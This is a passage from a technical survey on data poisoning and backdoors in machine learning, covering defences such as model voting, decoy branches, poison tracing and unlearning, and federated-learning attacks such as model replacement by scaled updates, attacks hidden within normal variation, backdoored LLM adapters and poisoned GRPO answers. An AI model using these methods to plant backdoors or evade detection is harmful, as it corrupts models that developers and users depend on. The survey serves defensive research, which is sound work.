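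They also extend voting to models that predict numbers, by taking the median prediction. Suppose 101 models, each trained on separate patient records, predict a warfarin dose, and 90 of the predictions are below a safe limit. The median stays below the limit as long as at least 51 predictions do, so an attacker would have to corrupt at least 40 models.

A much better scheme of this type may not exist. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, which Hammoudeh and Lowd say improves the guarantees slightly. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among models that learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

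Protecting a language model against 250 poisoned documents would require splitting its training data into at least 501 parts, even if every model gave the same answer. Souly and colleagues' largest run used 260 billion tokens, which would leave about 520 million per part. By their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a 26-million-parameter model, 500 times smaller than the one they trained. Every answer would also require running all 501 models, and the method chooses among labels rather than writing text.

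But if the number of documents an attack needs stays constant as the data set grows, the number of parts can stay constant too, and each part can grow with the data set. With 100 times as much text, each part could contain enough to train a model with 2.6 billion parameters. An attacker who knew the number of parts could still publish more documents.

### A decoy inside the network

Another approach, which needs less computation, is to let the network learn the backdoor in a part that the trainer can remove. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small second branch to an image network, running directly from the input to the final classifier. During training, the network outputs a weighted average of the two branches' predictions. The trainer deletes the small branch afterwards.

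The method relies on triggers being simpler than the real task. All the poisoned images contain a similar pattern, so a shallow branch can learn it quickly, whereas a task such as telling cats from dogs requires a deeper network. This difference fades during training because the main network eventually learns the backdoor too. Zhu and colleagues therefore add loss terms that encourage the shallow branch and the main network to use different features and make different predictions. Other terms reinforce what the shallow branch has already learned and discourage the main network from learning the same thing.

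They tested this on CIFAR-10 against ten kinds of backdoor, with 10% of the training data poisoned by default. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 93% of the time on average. With this one, success rates fell to around 1% or less, and average accuracy on clean images was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% for undefended networks. Training took 1,332 seconds with the defence and 1,052 without it. The trainer needs no verified examples and doesn't have to know whether the data contain poison.

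Zhu and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. One attack made the poisoned images harder to learn quickly, and another made them harder for the small branch in particular to learn. With the defence in place, neither attack succeeded more than 0.01% of the time, apparently because poison optimised against one network didn't work well on a newly trained one. These attackers could not adjust the poison during training, and all the tests used images. The researchers say that triggers with more complex meanings may defeat the method. A trigger such as a hat would be a hard test because it may be no simpler than the other features of a photograph.

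The defence arranges in advance for the network to store the backdoor in the small branch. The trainer can then delete that branch without having to find the backdoor or understand any of the branch's parameters.

### Tracing and removing poison

If these measures fail, the trainer may learn of the attack only when the deployed model misbehaves. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one such error and traces it back to the training examples that caused it. The method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then approximately removes a group's influence from the model to test whether the error depends on that group. It discards groups that the error does not depend on and repeats the process on the rest.

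The method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples in tests of six kinds of poisoning attack on image and malware classifiers, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It also withstood four attempts to mislead it. The trainer needs the training data and one clear example of the attack, but does not need to understand the model's parameters, because software calculates the effect of each group of training examples. At a detection rate of 96.8%, however, 16 of 500 poisoned examples would remain.

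Once the trainer has identified the poison, the surest remedy is to delete it and retrain from scratch. Machine unlearning tries to avoid the computation this takes by adjusting the existing model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained without the deleted examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of indiscriminate and targeted poisoning, even when allowed a fairly large amount of computation. The researchers conclude that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

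### Why repair is hard

By contrast, if the spam filter's owner finds the 101 dictionary emails, subtracting their words from the stored counts gives exactly the filter that the remaining mail would have produced. The repair takes almost no time, and it would work just as well if someone had replaced every word in the table with a meaningless code. It works because the filter is a simple sum over its training examples. In a neural network, each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so even if the parameters were readable, a training example would have no separate contribution to subtract.

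For a trainer who knows which examples are bad, the main obstacle is the computation needed to retrain. Splitting the data into 1,000 parts and training a separate model on each reduces this, because deleting one example means retraining only one model. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a "slow-down" attack on unlearning methods that switch to full retraining when their estimated error grows too large. The attacker contributes examples designed to push the error past that limit when they are deleted, which forces full retraining more often.

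Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails when the trainer can identify only some of the bad examples, because the poison still in the data reinstalls the trigger. More computation doesn't help, but a record of sources might let the trainer trace the other bad examples from the known ones. Schoepf and Foster propose an unlearning method that adjusts the model using only the poison the trainer has found. It reduced average accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

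Illegibility matters here mainly because it stops the trainer from finding the backdoor in the parameters and deleting it. A trainer who could do that would need neither full retraining nor complete records. The researchers who switched off features to suppress a planted change of language came close to this, but they already knew the trigger.

### Data that gives nothing away

A party that keeps and reads every example can still miss how the data will change a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed outputs containing anything other than properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60%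 of the time.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Researchers took a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers sometimes gave violent or otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so an attacker would need a model closely related to the target. Such a model is easy to get if the developer starts from a published one. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to patterns specific to a model's parameters rather than to any hidden meaning in the numbers. Language models asked to detect the trait in the data failed. The experiment planted a general preference rather than a backdoor. It also used fine-tuning data generated entirely by one model,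 so it doesn't show that a few such documents in a web-sized collection would have any effect.

Someone reading these numbers would have no reason to reject them, but with a record of their provenance, the trainer would at least know to examine the model that generated them.

### What guidance and law ask of developers

Official guidance relies largely on the simpler measures. The voluntary NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes defences without prescribing them. It discusses filtering data, robust training and inspecting finished models as defences against poisoning. It also suggests that publishers provide cryptographic hashes for data downloaded from the web, so that users can check what they receive.

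The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed guidance, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, which is also not binding, advises organisations to use reliable sources, track the provenance of data, verify its integrity with hashes and sign approved changes digitally. Hashes and signatures protect data after someone has approved it, so they depend on that approval being right.

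Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. It requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, explicitly including data poisoning. The article does not specify which measures to use or how strong an attack they must withstand.

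## Attack and defence experiments in federated learning

The server in federated learning has no training examples to filter, trace or delete, so its defences have to work on the participants' updates or on the combined model.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging, for models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. In each round, the server sends the current parameters w to a random fraction of the participants. Each selected participant k trains on its own nₖ examples, in small batches, for one or more passes, and returns the parameters wₖ. The server then computes a weighted average

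w_new = (n₁/n) · w₁ + … + (nₘ/n) · wₘ

where m is the number of selected participants and n is the number of examples they hold together. Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and training sets one parameter to 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on them. The new value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. In many versions the participants send only the change, wₖ − w, which is the update.

The weighting gives more influence to a participant that claims more examples, and the server can't count the examples itself. McMahan and colleagues list corrupted updates among the practical problems their paper doesn't address.

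*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses the function max(x, y) to illustrate the difference between corrupting local data and sending an arbitrary update. The function's gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training example can produce a gradient of 50, but a Byzantine participant can send one. Sending it requires breaking into the software on the device, which is harder than feeding that software bad data.

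### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how much an attacker gains by writing the update itself. Their server changes the joint model G by this rule:

G_new = G + (η/n) · [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)]

L₁ to Lₘ are the models that the selected participants send back, n is now the total number of participants, and η is the server's learning rate. If an attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits it unchanged, the joint model moves only a small part of the way towards X, and later rounds soon undo that. The attacker therefore enlarges the change before sending it:

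L = G + (n/η) · (X − G)

The server divides the change by the same factor, which leaves X − G. Near the end of training the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the new joint model is almost exactly X.

For example, suppose 100 participants train the umbrella model together, with η = 1, and the phrase's weight is 0. If an attacker wants a weight of 1.92 and sends a change of 1.92, the weight becomes only 0.0192, so the attacker has to send a change of 192 instead.

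Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on two federated learning tasks. In the first, 100 participants, ten per round, trained an image network on CIFAR-10, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. In the second, posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 users per round, trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker wanted it to complete a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". These backdoors work on unaltered inputs because the trigger is an ordinary feature of a picture or sentence.

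A single attacker using model replacement, selected in a single round, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then declined gradually. The attack did not reduce accuracy on the main task. An attacker who only poisoned its local data failed to install a backdoor in one round. With repeated attacks on the image network, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. On word prediction, model replacement achieved an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of the participants, or eight people. Data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many people to do as well: about 2,000 (2.5% of participants) according to the paper's results section, or 400 according to its introduction.

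Backdoors planted in the first rounds faded quickly because honest updates were still large, while those planted near convergence lasted much longer. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice than a slower attack over many rounds. It notes, however, that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade during the slower attack.

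Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, write that poisoning attacks "arise because of the uninterpretability of machine learning", but cite no evidence. Model replacement is a counterexample because it exploits the averaging rule and works on one named weight as well as on the word predictor's ten million parameters. They also attribute the attacks to participants' data and training being invisible to everyone else, which fits model replacement much better.

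### Rules that limit a bad minority

Robust aggregation replaces the average of participants' updates with the median or another rule that a few extreme updates cannot move far. If nine participants send an update of 1 and a tenth participant sends −100, the average is −9.1, which reverses the direction of training, but the median is 1.

The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the m largest and the m smallest, and averages the rest. Krum treats each update as a point in space and adds up its distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of updates and f the number of bad participants it should tolerate. It then selects the update with the smallest total. In the example, with f = 1, it counts the seven nearest. Each update of 1 is identical to eight others, so its total is 0, while the update of −100 has a total of 707. Multi-Krum repeats the selection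 and averages the selected updates. Norm clipping shrinks any update whose length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2, the −100 becomes −2 and the average is 0.7.

The table adds the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants and no attack.

| Rule | Result for nine 1s and one −100 | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.1 | 86.6% |
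| Median | 1 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | 1 | 86.6% |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 86.2% |
| Norm clipping, limit 2 | 0.7 | 86.6% |

Krum probably does so badly because it keeps one participant's update and discards what everyone else learned. The median can also lower accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, it reduced accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

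These rules make different assumptions about the number of attackers. The median needs an honest majority, while the trimmed mean and Krum need a good estimate of how many participants are malicious. If the server sets m = 1 and two of the ten participants send −100, one of those values remains after trimming and the result is about −11.6, worse than the plain average with one attacker. Multi-Krum can average c updates only if n − c is greater than 2f + 2, so with ten updates and one attacker it can use at most five. Norm clipping needs no such estimate, but every attacker can still send an update as large as the limit allows.

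### Attacks within the normal spread

The example is easy because the honest updates are identical. Real participants have different data, so their updates vary, and an attacker can send a harmful update that falls within the normal range. Suppose 80 honest updates are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and 20 attackers all send −1. An outlier filter would accept −1 because it is only one standard deviation below the honest average. The attack lowers the average from 1 to 0.6, but it lowers the median further, to about 0.36, because the median depends on how many values lie on each side of it and all 20 attackers' values lie below it.

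Baruch and colleagues based an attack on this idea. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, the attacker calculates the average and standard deviation of each parameter across the honest updates it can see, then shifts the average by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Fang and colleagues push against the direction of the honest average and search for a step size that the server's particular rule will accept. Such attacks showed that several rules protect much less well than their proofs had suggested. Liang and colleagues report that in Baruch and colleagues' experiments, controlling 15% of participants was enough to ruin a model that reads handwritten digits.

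A backdoor can hide in the same way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the malicious model to minimise

α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

where the first term covers both the main task and the backdoor, and the second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. Goldblum and colleagues likewise describe attackers who limit the length and variance of their updates to get past defences based on those quantities.

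Krum even made the attack easier. Late in training, honest updates scatter around the current joint model, so a backdoored model very close to it has the most near neighbours. In a test with 1,000 participants in one round, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to have its model chosen. The chosen model became the new joint model, so the attacker did not need to scale up its update.

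Norm clipping, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined with random noise, did better, again with 1,000 participants in a round. An attacker who controlled 50 participants could still insert the backdoor for some sentences, but for half of the ten test sentences this required model updates larger than the clipping limit of 15. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the attack completely but greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

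### What secure aggregation hides

All these rules except plain averaging require the server to see each update, and an update can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight per word, where the weights that change reveal exactly which words a person has typed. They expect the combined gradients of a dense neural network to reveal less, though attacks on those remain possible. A readable model can therefore make the privacy problem worse.

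Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In its basic form, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B each have an update of 1 and C has an update of −100. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 25.

| Participant | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
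|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +40 + 7 | 48 |
| B | 1 | −40 + 25 | −14 |
| C | −100 | −7 − 25 | −132 |
| Sum | −98 | 0 | −98 |

The masks cancel, so the server learns the correct sum. A real protocol draws them from such a wide range that each masked value looks random. The median of the masked values, −14, is meaningless, and so are Krum's distances between them. The server can tell from the sum that something is wrong, but not who caused it. A careful attacker would also keep the sum looking normal.

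This opacity is deliberate, because it protects honest participants from the server. Removing it would only partly help the defence, since attackers can make their updates look ordinary even to a server that sees them.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called detecting anomalies inside secure aggregation a difficult and open problem. Cryptographers have since designed protocols in which each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that its hidden update is shorter than the limit without revealing the update. This is enough for norm clipping, because the limit applies to each update separately. The median and Krum compare updates from different participants, which is harder when the updates are hidden. A proof of length also doesn't rule out a malicious update that is under the limit.

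Another approach is to test the combined model instead of the updates. eCampusOntario's *Defences for Federated Learning* describes BaFFLe, in which a random group of participants test each new combined model on their private data and compare its errors with those of models from earlier rounds. The server can reject a model whose errors have changed too much. This test should expose an attack that damages accuracy but, as in *BadNets*, is less likely to expose a backdoor if no tester has an example with the trigger.

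### How many participants an attacker can control

Research on robust aggregation often assumes that an attacker controls 20% or more of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is absurd for the largest systems. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25%. The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who corrupts data and 0.01% for one who takes over devices and writes the updates they send. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At the researchers' price of about $25 each, these would cost $2.5 million to buy, before the cost of running them undetected.

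They tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy on handwriting, CIFAR-10 and purchase records, with up to 34,000 participants. At the realistic shares of malicious participants, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point when the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Norm clipping protected about as well as the more elaborate rules and took far less computation. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants submitting malicious updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% with norm clipping. Limiting how many examples each participant may contribute also defended effectively against corrupted data.

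The main reason is sampling. If the server picks 50 participants per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker when 0.01% of participants are malicious, compared with practically every round when 25% are.

Shejwalkar and colleagues have weaker support for their claim that even plain averaging is highly robust. In the introduction, they report that accuracy on handwriting fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of participants wrote malicious updates, but in the results section they put the loss at about two points. Their measure is also generous, because it compares the highest accuracy reached in any round. They write that under plain averaging a single selected attacker stops all further learning, so the figures describe the best model the server could have saved, which may not be the last one.

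The work on backdoors gives a reason not to generalise from these results. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight Reddit users achieved a 50% success rate against plain averaging, though they were only 0.01% of the participants, a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. Norm clipping answers part of this objection, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues' clipping test used 50 attackers among the 1,000 participants in a round, and an attacker with 0.01% of all participants would almost never have that many. But the test measured the backdoor after a single round, so it doesn't show what a small group could achieve by submitting small malicious updates for months.

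Shejwalkar and colleagues separately studied federations of up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and found corrupted data harmless there even under plain averaging. They did not test malicious updates there because they think contracts, professional security and the risk of prosecution make such attacks unlikely. That is a judgement about motives and security. In a federation of ten, a single dishonest member would make up 10% of the participants.

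### Fine-tuning language models together

Federations that train language models together are usually small. Their members typically freeze the original parameters and use a method called LoRA to train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, so they rarely exchange whole models.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models with about 7 billion parameters each in a federation of ten participants, up to four of them malicious. The attackers poisoned their local data and enlarged their updates by 20%. Under plain averaging, a backdoor meant to make Llama 2 produce negative answers succeeded on 44–92% of triggered inputs, depending on the type of trigger. Two existing defences barely helped, and the backdoor still succeeded on 49–88% of triggered inputs under FLAME and 53–94% under FreqFed.

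Their own defence assumes that attackers send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest participants send varied ones because their data differ. Defences usually assume instead that bad updates are outliers. The server links any two participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then describes each participant by its position in the resulting network, for instance by its number of links. It looks for a cluster of at least six participants and ignores everyone outside it. With four attackers among ten participants, there are just enough honest ones to form that cluster.

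This reduced the negative-answer backdoor's success rate to 0% on Llama 2. According to the abstract, success rates fall below 10% throughout, but the paper's own results include 15%, 18% and 21% for other attacks on the same model. Success rates for an attack on sentiment classification stayed between 29% and 50%, though the models made the error the attacker wanted about as often without the trigger. Similarly, in the jailbreak experiments, undefended models complied with harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it, so the attack seems to have weakened their safety training in general rather than planted a backdoor.

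The method requires access to every individual update, so it can't work with ordinary secure aggregation. It also relies on attackers sending similar updates, so it can miss a lone attacker or a group that deliberately varies its updates.

Counting bad participants is less useful when every participant has some bad data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) studies poisoned examples scattered through the participants' own data sets, where there may be no clean majority of updates. The remedy is to filter examples before training, but filters designed for central training can greatly reduce accuracy. On one set of questions, one such filter, ONION, cut accuracy from about 46% to 10%, while *ProtegoFed*'s method kept it at 45%. These figures show how filtering affects accuracy but don't measure how much poison it removes.

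Some groups have no server, and each member exchanges adapters with a few neighbours. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, connected 16 members so that each had three neighbours. One attacker poisoned 15% or 30% of its own examples so that its model refused any request containing the word "BadMagic". The attacker was 6% of the group but supplied a quarter of what each neighbour averaged. The backdoor had little effect for about ten rounds, then spread. By the end, the neighbours' models refused requests containing the trigger word 48–63% of the time on average, though none of the neighbours had trained on a poisoned example.

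The CHORUS defence tests each adapter by running it instead of interpreting its parameters. In one test, the receiver shows the model an example in which a request containing an arbitrary word is refused, then sends a similar request containing the same word. A backdoored model is more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal. The receivers of an adapter pool their scores and decide by majority whether it is backdoored.

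The other test looks for a memorised refusal. The receiver collects sentences y that the suspect model tends to produce, and calculates

Δ(y) = average log-probability of y after seeing it in an example − average log-probability without the example

An ordinary model assigns y a much higher probability after seeing it. A model that has memorised y already assigns it a high probability, so Δ is close to zero. The receiver divides this Δ by the Δ for its own model and rejects the adapter if the ratio is very low.

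In the main experiment, each test alone missed 8–10% of the attacker's adapters, but the tests together caught them all. The neighbours' refusal rate fell to at most 2.2%, about the same as a clean model's, and the members rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. A method that compared the parameters directly rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. However, CHORUS made training three to four times slower. It is designed to detect refusals with a fixed wording, so, like BAIT, it benefits from advance knowledge of the kind of behaviour to expect.

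### Sharing answers instead of parameters

In reinforcement learning, members can help one another without exchanging any parameters. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied groups that use GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Members share the answers as plain text, and each trains its own model on all of them. An answer with score r gets the advantage

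A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for that question. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the scoring program checks only the final result and the format, an attacker can add anything it likes to a correct solution, and the addition gets the same reinforcement as the reasoning.

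An attacker who supplies all 12 answers to a question can increase the effect by deliberately making half of them wrong. If all the answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the models learn nothing from them. If a share p is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so the combined effect of the correct answers is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is greatest when p = 1/2.

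In the main tests, one of four members was malicious, the models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacks ran for 100 training steps. One defence accepted an answer only if the receiver's own model ranked each token among the 50 most likely. The other used a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer.

| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest members' models | Token check | Judge model |
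|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase before the solution | In almost 100% of answers within 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Stating that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Worked only after step 50 |
| Loading the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The receivers here could read everything the attacker sent, which a federated server usually can't. This made it possible to use a judge, which let through less than 4% of the answers with the planted phrase in a separate check. The judge also rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions. Blagoev and colleagues name deception as a likely weakness of the judge, but none of the attackers tried it.

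The long answers got past both defences because nothing in them was false. They came from the model itself and reached the right result, so they resemble clean-label poison. Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting a separate length limit for each task.

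## Proofs and measurements comparing central with distributed training

Poisoned examples can do exactly the same damage in federated learning as in central training. Suppose every participant computes one gradient per round on all its examples, and the server averages the gradients, weighting each by the participant's number of examples, as in federated averaging. This average equals the gradient that a central trainer would compute on the pooled data, so 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 have the same effect whether they are in a company's data set or on one participant's computer. In practice, participants usually take several steps per round, and only some of them take part in each round, so the match is approximate.

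The two settings differ more in what else an attacker can send and in how the defender can respond.

| | Central training | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can send | Examples, usually before training starts | Examples, or any update in any round the attacker joins |
| What the defender can see | Every example and, with good records, its source | Each update, or only the sum under secure aggregation |
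| What the defender can redo | Delete the bad examples and retrain | Exclude a participant, then return to an earlier model or start again with whoever is still available |

Federated learning looks worse in every row of the table, but the first row matters only if an attacker can achieve more by sending arbitrary updates than by supplying bad training examples. Researchers have proved results both for and against this.

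### When bad data can replace bad updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study personalised federated learning, in which each user k has a model θₖ and the server keeps a common model ρ. In the simplest version, training minimises the sum over all users of

(loss of θₖ on user k's data) + λ · ‖ρ − θₖ‖²

The second term pulls each user's model towards the common model ρ and makes ρ the average of the users' models. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary federated learning with a single model.

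Suppose nine honest users have plenty of data that fit a parameter value of 1, and a tenth user wants the common value, ρ, to be −1. The attacker could send false updates and keep adjusting them until ρ reaches −1. Once ρ settles there, the attacker's update stops changing. A fixed model with the value −19 would produce the same update, because nine 1s and one −19 average −1. The attacker can therefore invent inputs, label them as a model with the value −19 would, and follow the protocol honestly from then on. With enough of these examples, training brings the attacker's model close to −19 and the common model close to −1.

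The theorem applies this reasoning to any attack whose updates settle down in this way. It assumes that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and that the system recovers a user's preferred model if the user supplies enough data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the second condition for linear and logistic regression. They don't limit how much data the attacker may supply, so the two attacks are equal in effect but may take different amounts of effort. In linear regression a single poisoned example is enough, but its size grows with the number of users and its label grows with the square of that number, so a simple outlier check might catch it. Examples of ordinary size also work, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

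In a test on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the common model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. An effective attack took 2,000 artificial images, when ten users had supplied 60,000 honest ones. The gradient version of the attack failed when the researchers penalised the distance between ρ and θₖ instead of its square. This change caps each user's influence on the common model, much as the median does.

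Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the same poisoning works if users hand their data to a trusted central machine. Under their assumptions, moving to central training stops the attacker from writing updates but does not reduce the damage the attacker can do. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, except when training changes only the last layer.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

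*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested whether something similar holds for whole neural networks. Earlier comparisons had usually let the gradient attacker respond at every training step, while the data poisoner had to prepare everything in advance. In this paper, both attackers saw the network's current parameters at each step, but not the honest examples in the batch. The gradient attacker could then add false gradients, and the data poisoner false images, up to the same share of the batch.

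To make the images, the attacker calculates a harmful gradient from its own sample of similar data. It then adjusts an image's pixels until the image's gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one. Often no image can produce the harmful gradient exactly, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and the network has far more parameters.

When false gradients made up 1% of each batch, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. False images were less reliable. The most effective version used the attack that shifts the honest average by a multiple of its standard deviation. At 1%, it made training collapse in three of four runs under plain gradient descent. It never did so under Adam, a common training method that rescales each gradient. Under Adam, even 20% poison only lowered the best validation accuracy from 67% to between 61%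 and 63%, depending on the attack, although the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of four.

These results suggest that much of the apparent gap between the two kinds of attack comes from the attacker's chance to respond during training. Someone who plants text on a website before a developer collects it can neither respond during training nor see the parameters, so the experiment has little bearing on that kind of attack. It is more relevant to a system that keeps training on what its users submit, though few of those users would see the parameters either.

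### When false updates do more harm

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves that false updates can be strictly worse than false data. It compares them by uniform stability, the largest change in expected loss on any test example when one honest training example is replaced and the model is retrained. A stable method performs about as well on new data as on its training data.

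Their server uses a robust rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f updates that agree most closely, where n is the number of participants and f the number of bad ones. For convex losses, the bad participants add instability proportional to

- f/(n − f) in the worst case, if they can only poison their data
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)), if they can send any update and make up at least a third of the participants

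Both expressions leave out constant factors, so their growth matters more than their values. With 15 participants, going from five bad ones to seven raises the first from 0.5 to 0.875 and the second from 1 to 2.6.

The gap exists partly because the loss function limits what a poisoned example can do. Suppose no example can produce a gradient outside the range from −1 to 1, and that five of ten honest participants send 1 and the other five send −1. If five poisoners also send 1, the rule averages the ten 1s, discards the honest −1s and gets 1. If five Byzantine participants send 2 instead, the ten closest updates are the five 2s and the five honest 1s, and their average is 1.5, which no set of examples could produce.

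The other reason is that Byzantine participants can watch the honest updates during training, while a poisoner has to commit to a data set before training starts. If a single honest example changes, Byzantine participants can reverse their attack, so two nearly identical data sets can lead to very different models.

This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which concerns plain averaging and attacks that settle on a target, because Boudou and colleagues study a robust rule and attacks that may change course at any time. They leave open whether the gap also grows in this way when fewer than a third of participants are malicious. In their simulation with 15 participants, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst data poisoning at every number of attackers from one to seven, but this could reflect a constant factor. Attackers could plausibly make up a third of a federation of three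 hospitals, but not of one with a billion phones, where realistic estimates are well below 1%.

Cryptography could remove much of the Byzantine participant's advantage. Each participant would commit to a data set at the start and provide a zero-knowledge proof that its updates come from that data. Boudou and colleagues note that a participant could still commit to poisoned data. Such a participant would be in much the same position as someone poisoning a central data set, except that the server still could not read the examples.

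### Honest but unusual data

A robust rule must discount suspicious updates, some of which may be honest. Suppose ten hospitals each report a number, at most one of them is lying, and the server wants the average of the honest reports. Nine report 0 and one reports 9. If the 9 is false, the right answer is 0. If the 9 is true and one of the zeros is false, the right answer is the average of eight 0s and one 9, which is 1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5.

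Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that differences between participants can put a floor under the error of any training method. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, adapted that proof to attackers who can only poison data. In the worst case, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least

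(1/4) · δ · ζ²/μ

δ = f/n is the share of bad participants, ζ² is an upper bound on the mean squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their average, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. In the hospital example, with the loss ¼(θ − x)², δ is 0.1, μ is 1 and ζ² is 2, so the floor is 0.05. The answer 0.5 gives an excess loss of 0.0625, slightly above the floor. If the unusual hospital reported 18 instead of 9, the smallest possible worst-case error would double and the resulting excess loss would quadruple.

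The floor exists because the server has no independent way to check which numbers are true, even though it has every number in this example. A central trainer that pools the hospitals' records has the same problem until it asks the unusual hospital how it got its figure or compares the records with another source. Secure aggregation prevents both checks.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can still reach the exact optimum, with no error floor, if the differences between participants are mild or the model has enough capacity to fit everyone's data. Many large neural networks may have that capacity, but spare capacity also makes it easier for a model to learn a backdoor.

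### What robust rules cost unusual participants

Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when robust rules treat honest variation in the data as error. They divided handwritten digits unevenly among 20 participants, all of them honest, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4% and Krum 89.9%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

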